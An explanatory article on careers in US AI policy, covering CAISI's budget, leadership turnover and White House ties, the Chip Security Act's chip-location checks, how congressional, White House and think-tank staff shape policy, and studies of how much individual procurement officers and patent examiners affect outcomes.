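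A guideline is harder to ignore when a large customer insists on it. In March, GSA, which buys technology for much of the government, announced that CAISI would help it evaluate AI models and write checklists for other agencies. If GSA refused to buy a model that failed a test, the developer would lose sales, which would give CAISI some indirect power over companies. GSA has not reported rejecting a model because of this work.

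Security agencies may also use CAISI's findings, but they keep most of their decisions secret. In Congress, the findings have so far influenced arguments more than laws. Senator Ted Budd (2026), for example, cited CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek models when he asked the White House to let the centre continue publishing. He said the research helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, but gave no example.

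### How much money and how many people?

The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported funding of $10 million a year for CAISI. Some other published figures are much higher, usually because they cover all of NIST's work on AI. The explanatory statement for the 2026 spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, gives NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million for work through CAISI, so the centre could get less than $10 million.

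CAISI's predecessor also received $10 million in July 2024 from a federal fund for modernising technology, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Transformer counts half of a $10 million loan from that fund, apparently the same award, towards CAISI's 2026 funding, which brings the year's total to about $15 million. But the award was a one-off, so it cannot pay for permanent jobs.

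The centre's regular funding has not grown since it began. Congress also gave NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute in fiscal year 2024, and two members asked unsuccessfully for another $10 million, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*.

Several proposals would increase funding for federal AI testing. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million for fiscal year 2027, but part of this would go to grants to make AI chips more secure and verify their location. The same plan would cut NIST's total budget by $547 million, to about $1.3 billion, which could leave much less money for the measurement science that supports AI testing.

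A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish the centre in law, which would make it harder for an administration to close. According to Transformer, the bill would also authorise $20 million for it. Another draft would authorise $100 million, but has little chance of passing in this Congress. If either passed, Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

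CAISI's careers page gives no headcount. Transformer reported in July that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI and almost six times the funding, while the Associated Press put the UK budget at about eight times CAISI's. The two funding comparisons are roughly consistent, since they imply UK budgets of about $90 million (six times $15 million) and $80 million (eight times $10 million). They differ mainly in whether they count the technology fund in CAISI's funding.

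The UK institute has no regulatory powers either, but it has recruited people with strong connections in government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency, as interim director. CAISI has also attracted well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, who was its head of AI safety in July and had previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

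The UK institute may have published more findings because it is larger, better connected or both. CAISI is small enough that one more skilled tester could noticeably increase the number of models it examines. But hiring more testers would not by itself make senior officials listen to them.

### Three changes at the top in 2026

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job, and Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The Associated Press says the government fired him, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, described a change in the plan to make him director and corrected an earlier version of the story that said he would leave the centre. He clearly lost the top job, but it is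 less clear whether he had to leave CAISI at once.

Burns had the kind of experience that CAISI needs and struggles to attract. If the reported reason is right, that experience also counted against him. Someone from a company in dispute with the administration may face the same problem, at least in a post senior enough for the White House to notice.

Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody had given a reason when Collins (2026) reported the resignation in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, while also running the rest of the agency.

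Testing continued through at least some of this turmoil. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that staff were still examining frontier models much as they had under President Biden. But a part-time acting director has less time to take urgent results to the White House or to defend staff when officials dislike their findings.

### Should the White House be closer?

The White House has become more involved in CAISI since the spring. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials around April to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

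In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Days earlier, the president's order on classified testing had put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of measuring models' cyber abilities. The order lets the NSA director decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do work CAISI was already doing.

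Despite the halt, the GLM-5.2 assessment came out in July. But members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, and the Associated Press reported in November that CAISI was no longer publishing its research.

There can be good reasons for secrecy. A detailed report on how to get past a model's safeguards could help criminals, and developers may share less if they expect the government to publish weaknesses in their models. But outside researchers cannot find mistakes in a test they have never seen, and staff scientists who cannot publish have less to show future employers.

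In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters. The Associated Press then reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI still formally reports to the director of NIST.

Critics worry that the White House could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. A tester might discover, for example, that an American model gives useful help with a biological weapon just as the administration is promoting the model's developer abroad. Nobody has publicly documented the White House altering a CAISI result, but because few reports come out, outsiders would find it difficult to notice.

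Others think that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The June dispute over Anthropic's models gives this argument some support, because CAISI was formally independent of the White House but still seems to have had little influence. An expert who works near Kratsios has a better chance of explaining a test result before the president's advisers decide.

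Both sides could be right, since an official can gain influence over decisions while losing the freedom to contradict them in public. An engineer considering a job at CAISI might welcome the change if she mainly wants to inform officials, but she would have good reason to worry if she wants to give the public an independent account of AI models. By November the closer relationship had not brought a permanent director or a larger regular budget.

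## What can technical people do in Congress, the White House and think tanks?

Engineers at BIS and CAISI mostly carry out policies that others have chosen. Congressional aides, White House advisers and think tank researchers usually get involved earlier, while a bill or presidential plan is still a draft. They cannot issue a rule or refuse an export licence, so they have to persuade people who can.

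### Personal offices and committees in Congress

In one week, a technical aide in a senator's personal office might prepare the senator for a vote, meet a chip company's lobbyists, draft a letter to BIS and answer a constituent's complaint about a data centre. The aide mainly influences what the senator pays attention to, which bills they co-sponsor and which lobbyists they believe. 80,000 Hours warns that staff can work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session, handling several urgent problems at once with little guidance.

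A committee aide spends more of her time on the wording of bills. She negotiates it with the other party's staff, asks agencies for comments and works with the lawyers who turn it into legal language. Then she prepares members for the "markup", the meeting where the committee amends a bill and votes on it. Most bills must pass through a committee, so committee staff can change or stop a proposal that an aide in a personal office can only recommend.

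As a rule of thumb based on these differences, 80,000 Hours expects Senate jobs to matter more than House jobs, committee jobs more than personal office jobs, and majority staff jobs more than minority staff jobs, other things being equal. It also says that one influential member can matter more than a whole committee.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, technical expertise is more important in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional jobs. Junior congressional staff are also paid little. But offices ask for few formal credentials, and a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years.

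### How a chip-tracking bill reached the defence bill

Technical people can advise on bills such as the Chip Security Act. It would require exporters to be able to verify where their advanced AI chips are, so that BIS can find out if a chip licensed for Malaysia has gone to China.

One way to check is to send the chip a signal from a trusted server and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

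maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. The method would not catch a Chinese company that rents the chip over the internet, because the chip would still be in its licensed location.

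Technical knowledge was important before the bill existed. Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its chips after selling them. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, disagreed. *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, 2025) reported that independent experts agreed with him that the technology was readily available. Foster also wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a valid licence, which would be harder to build.

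Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) three days after that report, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later, with Foster's support. By July there was a revised House draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which differed from the Senate bill in several technical respects:

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, July 2025 |
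|---|---|---|
| Deadline for location checks | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year |
| Acceptable methods | Any that are "feasible and appropriate" | Site audits, company certifications, timed signals, or others that Commerce accepts |
| Products covered | Chips and computers in certain export-control categories | The same, but Commerce may limit the rules to products marketed for AI data centres |
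| New hardware | Commerce could require it | Nothing directs Commerce to require it for location checks |
| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to do it | Nothing directs Commerce to require a "kill switch" |

Some of these changes solve practical problems. A data centre cut off from the internet cannot answer a timed signal, but an inspector can count its chips. Allowing software checks saves companies from having to redesign their chips. Other changes, such as the longer deadline, mostly help manufacturers.

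It isn't public who asked for each change. Bill Huizenga said that the bill had benefited from "administration technical assistance and industry feedback", according to his office's *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*. Technical assistance usually means agency staff comment on a draft without taking a position on it, so an engineer at BIS may have shaped the text without working in Congress.

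The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, although experts still disagreed about it. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. If he is right, it helped to have someone who could discuss the engineering directly with the company.

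The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could give attackers a new way into the chips. The July draft directs Commerce to prioritize reducing such risks when it requires improved mechanisms, but Commerce would need engineers to judge whether a particular design is safe.

Supporters then tried to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga's later version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, starts with a government assessment of possible tracking methods. Starting with a study gives technical staff more say over the form of any requirement, but can also delay it.

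A related bill, the AI Overwatch Act, entered the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills on 3 December. Scott alone could have kept the tracking requirement out of the package at that point, even if the engineering was good.

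The defence bill the House released a few days later included all three, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

### What happens to staff when the majority changes

Bills that have not become law expire when a new Congress begins in January 2027. If the Chip Security Act is among them, its supporters would have to reintroduce it, and staff who had spent 18 months negotiating it might have left.

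*Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that Democrats will take the majority in January. When control of a chamber changes, the new majority chooses the committee chairs, decides which bills get a hearing, and gets the larger share of committee staff money, traditionally about two-thirds in the House. Democratic committee offices can therefore hire, while many Republican committee aides have to find other work. Those who stay can still negotiate and write amendments, but they no longer set the agenda.

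In a personal office, an aide's job depends more on whether the member was re-elected. Newly elected members of both parties have whole offices to fill, so the weeks around January are a good time to apply. A committee staff that has just lost part of its budget may especially welcome fellows with outside funding.

### Coordination at the White House

White House offices influence policy mainly by getting agencies to agree with each other and with the president. Dean Ball, who has described this work in unusual detail, was a senior adviser at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from mid-April to August 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. He led the drafting of the administration's AI Action Plan, which makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies on subjects ranging from data centres to monitoring Chinese AI developers.

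In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball gives examples of requests that might reach an adviser on the first morning. A State Department official needs a speech approved within two hours. Another department wants advice on spending $27 million before the money expires. Three congressional offices want help with draft bills, and 27 lobbyists and interest groups want meetings. He estimates that a new adviser has 20 or 30 minutes to think about each request, and five minutes at most by the end of the first month.

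Ball writes that most White House offices have "no shalls at their disposal, only shoulds". OSTP could not make the Commerce Department change its export rules, for example, so Ball had to obtain "clearance", which means an agency's agreement to the text. He did this in several steps:

1. He wrote a first draft in about two weeks, relying mostly on research he had done before he joined the government.
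2. He sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it, so that staff elsewhere could not hold up the whole plan. This created between 20 and 40 separate negotiations.
3. He visited agencies to win over their leaders, and used AI models to predict objections before officials raised them.
4. White House offices saw the full plan about a month before publication, and the agencies saw it at the very end.

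When two agencies wanted conflicting changes, Ball could choose between them because he was responsible for the text. In Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he calls this "holding the pen". It gave him influence even though his office had no authority over the agencies. He says about three-quarters of the final plan was already in the draft by late April, almost three months before the president announced it.

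The plan also gave Republican sponsors of the Chip Security Act a useful argument. It recommended location checks for advanced chips, so they could present their bill as carrying out the president's policy, even though the recommendation had no legal force. Ball's office did not invent the idea, since both versions of the bill came out two months before the plan.

Ball's influence also depended on events outside his control. In May 2025 the administration reorganised the National Security Council, and work on AI passed to him by default. He thought this made OSTP stronger within the White House but weaker in disputes with cabinet departments, because it had lost a powerful ally. By his account, OSTP had about 25 to 30 staff when he left, compared with roughly 150 under President Biden.

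Ball also found that the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas because there was so little time, and that his technical knowledge did not help much once the plan was finished. Someone who understands how a language model stores its working memory may not know how to get an intelligence agency to change its priorities. Ball told Lawfare that implementation was "an entirely separate skillset" that he did not have, which was one reason he left. An engineer with years of experience in the agencies might have been more useful at that stage, though less useful in drafting the plan.

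These are the recollections of Ball himself, who has every reason to remember the project as a success. He also calls himself a writer first, so his case is better evidence for the value of clear writing and a good grasp of AI than for that of an engineering background. The president had ordered the plan before Ball arrived, and OSTP would have produced one without him, but it is much harder to know how different it would have been.

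### Think tanks and contractors

Unlike White House advisers, think tank researchers have time for detailed analysis. A technical researcher may spend most of a week modelling how many chips a smuggling network could move, then write a four-page summary for congressional staff and discuss it with two of them. She may also comment on a proposed BIS rule or help a committee find witnesses. 80,000 Hours notes that the most effective think tanks build enough trust with officials to get an idea to the right person at the right time.

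Engineers outside government can also build prototypes. One team used publicly available software to show that timed location checks worked on Nvidia's H100 chip. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, "a small team of generalist software engineers" built it in a few weeks. The prototype is evidence against the claim that such checks are infeasible, but it does not show that they would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might want to fake the results.

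The location checks are a well-documented example of outside technical work on a chip bill, but they show how hard it is to prove influence. Before Cotton introduced the bill, Tim Fist, a former engineer working at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the checks would identify the country a chip was in, which he argued would help BIS decide which chips to investigate. Two months later, the House draft listed timed signals to a trusted server as an acceptable method.

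Given this sequence of events, outside researchers may have influenced the bill, but Foster had the expertise to propose the checks himself, and Huizenga credited the administration and industry. Stronger evidence would be an email in which a researcher supplied wording that later appeared in the bill, or an account from the aide who drafted it. There seems to be no public evidence of either kind. Think tanks often claim influence based on timing alone, so it is worth asking them for stronger evidence.

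Even successful researchers wait a long time between results. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that if people judged think tanks by whether governments adopted their policies, "most would probably fail most of the time". 80,000 Hours therefore thinks junior researchers usually gain more from the skills and contacts than from any direct effect on policy.

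Someone in government will probably read a contractor's study, because the agency that pays for it wants an answer. But the agency also chooses the question and may keep the result confidential. An engineer who wants to argue that a chip rule is a mistake will usually find that easier at a think tank.

### Party ties and donations

Political affiliation matters most in Congress, where aides almost always work for one party and rarely switch. Civil servants are formally nonpartisan. Some think tanks avoid any party connection, while others supply staff to administrations that share their views. Ball returned to one of the latter, the Foundation for American Innovation, when he left the White House.

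Administrations check the loyalty of the people they appoint. Ball says the questions he faced tested whether he could predict and explain the president's position on subjects the president had probably never discussed. He adds that every administration screens its appointees.

A small political donation can also affect job prospects. Federal campaigns must disclose the names and employers of people who give more than $200, so a hiring official can easily look up an applicant's donations. 80,000 Hours warns that donating to a candidate, registering with a party or joining a partisan student group may help an applicant get jobs with one party and hurt their chances with the other, especially for posts with strict vetting. This is career advisers' judgement, and nobody appears to have measured how many applicants lose jobs this way. Someone undecided between a Senate office and a career at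 BIS may still want to consider this before donating.

Good relations with an administration may not last either. By July 2026 Ball was working for OpenAI, and a senior official in the administration he had served was publicly attacking his views on regulation, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

### Which institutions matter most?

In November 2025, 80,000 Hours listed the five types of institution it considers most promising for work on US AI policy. It numbers them but calls them "best guesses" and doesn't say that the order is a ranking. It reasons that the best places to work have formal power, informal power or both.

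| Institution | Why it could matter | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. White House | Sets priorities, proposes the budget and can act within hours in a crisis | Small staff; relies on agencies to carry out its plans |
| 2. Federal departments | Write and enforce rules; fund about $200 billion of research a year | Slow and cautious; answer to both the president and Congress |
| 3. Congress | Passes laws and sets the budget | Most bills fail or have to join a larger one |
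| 4. State governments | Often act faster; large companies may follow one state's rules everywhere | Congress can override many of their laws |
| 5. Think tanks and advocacy groups | Supply ideas and people to the other four | No formal authority; influence is irregular |

States are on the list partly because of recent AI laws. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks, and New York later passed its own transparency law. 80,000 Hours thinks that state jobs are easier to get and that one capable technical hire can make a large difference in a small office, but that federal jobs usually have more potential impact.

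The reasoning about formal powers is easy to check, because anyone can look up which office may refuse a licence, but the reasoning about informal influence rests on historical examples and the advisers' own judgement. 80,000 Hours does not compare the impact of people who worked in different institutions. It also gives little information about anyone's chances of being hired. OSTP, one of the five White House offices it recommends, has about 30 people, so it can't have many openings for engineers.

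Others would put more emphasis on advocacy, which 80,000 Hours groups with think tanks in its fifth category. Michael Dickens, whom the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned to look for neglected work on AI, argues that many people already study which policies would be good, but too few try to get them adopted. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. He also thinks advanced AI may arrive before researchers reach a consensus, so governments should start with the policies that already look sensible.

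Two of his four top project ideas are talking to policymakers about catastrophic risks from AI and writing legislation to reduce those risks. Writing legislation could suit a technical person who can turn a vague demand for "safety testing" into a requirement that a company could follow and an inspector could check.

Dickens was not replying to 80,000 Hours, and he admits he has no background in policy. His argument also assumes AI could cause human extinction. The three-to-one estimate may exaggerate the shortage of advocates, because many people with "researcher" in their job title spend much of their time briefing officials. Even if advocates are scarce, another one will achieve little unless someone in power wants to listen.

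The lobbying on the Chip Security Act gives his view some support. The legislative tracking site Legis1 counts 31 lobbying firms registered on the bill. The organisations it names include Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Google, but only two AI safety groups. One of them, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, has made a technical case for the location checks, including audits for data centres that are not connected to the internet. Although safety advocates were outnumbered, the committee approved the bill unanimously over the chip industry's objections, so the number of lobbyists on each side is a poor guide to how much one more advocate would achieve.

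## How much difference can one official make?

How much one more person achieves, in advocacy or inside an agency, depends on four quantities:

impact = (chance that the job touches an important decision × change the person causes × value of that change) − what the replacement would have achieved

The "change" is the difference between having this person in the job and leaving it empty. If an official estimates the change by comparing herself with her replacement and then subtracts the replacement's achievements, she subtracts those achievements twice.

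### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an engineer is thinking of joining BIS for two years. She puts the chance that she will work on an important chip rule at 10%. If she does, she expects to raise the chance that BIS closes a particular loophole by five percentage points, and closing it would keep 100,000 chips from military buyers. Her expected contribution is:

0.10 × 0.05 × 100,000 = 500 chips

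The runner-up for the job would also have had a 10% chance of working on the rule, but would have raised the chance of closing the loophole by only four percentage points, which comes to 400 chips. The engineer's counterfactual impact is therefore 100 chips, a fifth of what her work appears to achieve.

The answer changes a lot with the replacement, and also with whether closing the loophole is a good idea:

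| What happens if she turns the job down | Impact if closing the loophole does good | Impact if closing it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly weaker candidate takes it (four points) | +100 | −100 |
| Nobody takes it | +500 | −500 |
| A stronger candidate takes it (six points) | −100 | +100 |
| Someone takes it who makes closing the loophole less likely (minus two points) | +700 | −700 |

The right-hand column shows the engineer's impact if each chip kept out does as much harm as it does good in the other column, perhaps because the buyers turn to Chinese manufacturers and help them grow. If she is 70% sure that closing the loophole is good, her expected impact in the top row falls from 100 to 40. If she thinks good and harm are equally likely, it is zero in every row.

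Errors also multiply. If each of the three numbers she multiplied to get 500 chips could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 19 to 13,500. She cannot use an estimate this rough to rank two similar jobs, but she can use it to see which assumption to investigate. Here she would learn more by finding out who else applied than by refining the number of chips.

The value of a policy change is easy to overestimate. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws to address it in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws mainly addressed prescriptions while illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase. A congressional aide who got a clause into one of those laws may have had very little effect on the number of deaths, even if the clause changed the text a great deal. Similarly, an engineer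 who closes a loophole in the rules on chip shipments may find that buyers have already switched to renting chips abroad.

An official's chance of influencing an important decision depends partly on rank. 80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil-service job as a first step into AI policy, because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior position.

### Procurement officers

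Researchers have measured how much individual officials affect results, but mostly in government purchasing. Thousands of procurement officers do similar jobs there, and records show what they paid and whether the contracted work was late or over budget.

In the largest study, *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) examined 16 million purchases of off-the-shelf goods in Russia. They used the text of the contracts to sort purchases into narrow categories and compare the prices of nearly identical items. Many officers bought for several organisations, and many organisations used several officers. If a hospital starts paying less for the same item when a new officer takes over, and the officer's other clients also pay less than usual, the officer is probably the reason.

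Officers and organisations together explained 39% of the variation in prices, and individual officers accounted for about half of that. If the worst-performing quarter of buyers (officers and organisations combined) had done as well as those at the 75th percentile, the government would have saved about 12%, or $10 billion a year. Buyers who paid less also tended to have fewer problems such as delays and cost overruns, so they were not simply getting lower prices by accepting lower quality.

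In the same study, the effect of a policy depended on who carried it out. Russia sometimes gives domestic goods an advantage by paying winning bidders who offer foreign goods only 85% of their bid. This cut prices by 12% when the least effective quarter of buyers applied it, but by only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did, and some of the best buyers ended up paying more. An engineer who helps write a chip rule might therefore ask who will apply it, since a rule that works well for experienced licensing officers may work badly for new ones.

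These results come from a job in which performance is unusually easy to measure. When an officer buys a standard item, the main aim is to pay as little as possible within the rules. A licensing officer's performance is harder to measure because she has to weigh a lost sale against a risk to security.

American evidence on more complicated purchases is about whole offices, not individual officials. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) studied federal contracts for services and public works at 96 bureaus from 2010 to 2015. It measured competence by federal employees' survey ratings of the quality of their own unit's work.

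Simply comparing agencies would have been misleading. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest ratings but worse delays and overruns than the two lowest-rated agencies, probably because they buy more difficult things. The researchers therefore looked at what happened after relatively young, highly paid staff died. A well-run office should cope with such a loss better than a badly run one, and the timing of a death is unrelated to how difficult the office's contracts are.

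By this method, an increase of one standard deviation in competence (roughly the difference between an average bureau and one better than five-sixths of the others) reduced delays by 23%, cost overruns by 29%, and the number of renegotiations by half. The estimates are valid only if a death affects contracts solely through the office's competence, which is hard to verify.

Decarolis and colleagues also found evidence, which they call suggestive, that an office's competence depends more on cooperation among employees than on skills or incentives. If the same is true at BIS or CAISI, a brilliant engineer may achieve little in an office where the lawyers, engineers and investigators do not work well together.

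### Officials who disagree with the president

An engineer may also wonder how well she would work for an administration she opposes. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) studied this by linking federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, then matching more than 15,000 procurement officers to about 1.1 million contracts for services and public works.

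Comparing Democratic officers with Republican ones would have mixed up politics with other differences between the two groups. The researchers instead compared each officer with herself, before and after the White House changed hands. They measured the cost overrun on each contract as:

cost overrun = (actual cost − initial cost) ÷ initial cost

The average cost overrun was 18.6%. It was about one percentage point higher when the officer and the president belonged to different parties, a relative increase of roughly 6%. Most of the effect came from contracts of at least $25,000, where an officer's effort and judgement probably matter more. For these contracts the difference was 1.8 points, or about $18,000 on a contract worth $1 million. Longer projects also ran later when the parties differed.

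The effect was about the same size for both parties. There was no sign that politically opposed officers received harder contracts or heavier workloads. In a separate survey, federal employees reported working harder and identifying more with their agency's mission when their own party held the White House. Lower morale is therefore a plausible explanation, though the survey does not prove it.

This effect is fairly small, and most of these officers evidently kept doing their jobs. But procurement officers seldom have to carry out a policy they consider dangerous. An engineer who believes selling advanced chips to China is a serious mistake might find it much harder to process licences for those sales than a procurement officer finds it to buy cleaning services under a president she voted against.

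The data also end before 2025. Over the study period, Spenkuch and colleagues found almost no change in the political make-up of the civil service when the presidency changed parties, and no sign that officials' politics affected their careers. Job protections have weakened since then, which may have changed how officials behave under a president they oppose.

### Patent examiners

Patent examiners are the closest well-studied equivalent to licensing officers. Both read technical applications, compare them with legal criteria, and can approve, refuse or narrow what the applicant asked for. On average, an examiner spends about 18 hours on an application, spread over several years.

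*Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) followed nearly 10,000 patent applications filed in January 2001. Examiners with less than two years' experience granted about 66% of them, while those with at least eight years granted about 77%. The experienced examiners also cited fewer earlier inventions and were more likely to approve an application without asking for any changes.

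The European Patent Office's decisions on many of the same inventions give some reason to doubt that veterans are better at recognising a good application quickly. Experienced American examiners were more likely than new ones to grant patents on inventions the European office had rejected, but experience made no clear difference when the European office had granted a patent. European examiners make mistakes too, so Lemley and Sampat do not claim to know which group was right.

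Working conditions may explain part of the gap. The Patent Office expects examiners to work faster as they are promoted. In one example, a GS-7 examiner handling data-processing applications had about 45 hours to do the same amount of credited work that a GS-12 examiner had to finish in 32. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7, the office's grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points. Giving the same examiner more time might therefore affect an applicant's outcome more than assigning a different examiner would.

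Examiners also affect the patents they approve. In *Crafting Intellectual Property Rights*, Feng and Jaravel (2020) found that, among granted patents, a one-standard-deviation difference between examiners changed the number of later citations by 24% and the rate of lawsuits by 64%. Patents from examiners who demanded fewer changes to the wording tended to lead to more lawsuits and to be invalid more often. In *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes*, Schuster (2023) found that lenient examiners issue broader patents, which are worth more to their owners.

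A licensing officer makes similar choices when she sets the conditions of a licence. Two officers may both approve a sale of chips to a data centre in Malaysia, one requiring regular inspections and the other accepting the buyer's written promise. A study that counted only approvals and refusals would miss this difference.

A patent examiner's decision can have large consequences for applicants. *What Is a Patent Worth?* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2020) found that start-ups that won a first patent because they happened to get a lenient examiner had 55% higher employment growth and 80% higher sales growth five years later. These are private gains to the companies, and some may have come at the expense of competitors.

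Most of these studies assume that applications are assigned to examiners largely at random. If lenient examiners receive better applications, the researchers may be measuring differences between applications rather than between examiners. Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, tested the assumption on 2.7 million applications and rejected it. They found that examiners specialise in particular technologies even within small teams, and more so in semiconductors than in computing.

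This weakens the studies but does not overturn them all. Feng and Jaravel repeated their analysis in teams that assign applications by the last digit of the serial number, which is unrelated to an application's quality. They also used the fact that an examiner who has just finished a case is more likely to receive the next one. Both methods gave results similar to the original ones, so the finding that examiners affect the patents they grant is better supported than most.

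### What carries over to chips and AI

Given these studies, licensing officers at BIS probably also reach different results on similar cases. If they differed as much as new and experienced patent examiners do, and two officers each reviewed 300 comparable applications in a year, one would approve about 33 more than the other. No published study seems to measure the actual gap.

A study of how much individual licensing officers differ would be feasible. BIS handles tens of thousands of applications a year, and a researcher with access to its records could look for cases that the bureau assigned by workload rather than difficulty. She could then compare how often each officer's approved shipments failed a later inspection. But BIS inspects only a small share of shipments, and the study would count undetected smuggling as a success for the officer who approved the shipment.

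An individual licensing officer may also have less freedom than a patent examiner. Experienced examiners can approve an application alone, whereas several departments may review an export licence application and political appointees can intervene. They could correct an officer's mistakes or overrule her good decisions, and either would reduce the difference she makes.

These methods don't work on a single rule. BIS wrote one rule on remote access to chips in November 2026, under particular political pressure, and there are no similar rules by other engineers to compare it with. A historian with access to the drafts could find out who proposed an exemption and who opposed it. That would be good evidence of what one engineer contributed, but it wouldn't show what her replacement would have proposed.

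Assessments of AI models are somewhere in between. CAISI could have two teams test the same model separately and compare their results, which would show how much the results depend on the tester. The comparison would not show whether any official acted differently because of the results.

The important decisions may also be too rare to show up in an average. Suppose an engineer spends 20 years on routine classifications and once notices that a proposed threshold leaves out memory bandwidth. Catching that omission could matter more than everything else she does. Studies of a million contracts cannot test this argument, so career advice about such jobs relies heavily on individual cases and judgement.

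### Would someone else do the job as well?

Replaceability is the extent to which a job's results would stay the same if the next candidate did it. The idea was once prominent in advice about doing good through work, but Todd (2015) concedes in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* that 80,000 Hours sometimes presented it in a misleadingly simple way. He argues that when someone turns down a skilled job, employers often leave it empty because they can't find a suitable substitute.

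It is unclear how often this happens in AI policy. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out that the next-best candidate would probably have had similar skills and values. This may be especially true of fellowships and think tanks that attract people worried about advanced AI. A post at BIS that requires knowledge of both chip design and export law probably has fewer good applicants, so a qualified engineer may make more difference there, even if the daily work is less related to AI safety.

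The same article suggests that people look for useful work that their colleagues would not have done. For example, a licensing officer could write a program that finds applications from different companies with the same delivery address. Someone else in her job might have reviewed licences just as well but not thought of writing the program.

Vacancies strengthen the case for joining. BIS has lost many experienced staff, and each unfilled post leaves more work for the people who remain. Research on procurement gives some idea of the harm. Decarolis and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Warren, which used waves of retirements to show that shortages of procurement specialists had an economically important effect on the results of federal contracts. *Workload and R&D procurement* (2022) summarises Warren's explanation that busier officers have less time for each task and so write worse specifications.

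A new recruit to an understaffed office could therefore help by doing work that nobody else would have done and by giving colleagues more time for their own. But she may receive less training, because the people who would have taught her have left. She could even slow the office down in her first year.

A vacant post is not always an available job, because the agency may lack the money to fill it or its leaders may not want the work done. If there is no money, an engineer changes nothing by applying. If the leaders do not want the work done, she might get the job and then find that nobody reads her reports.

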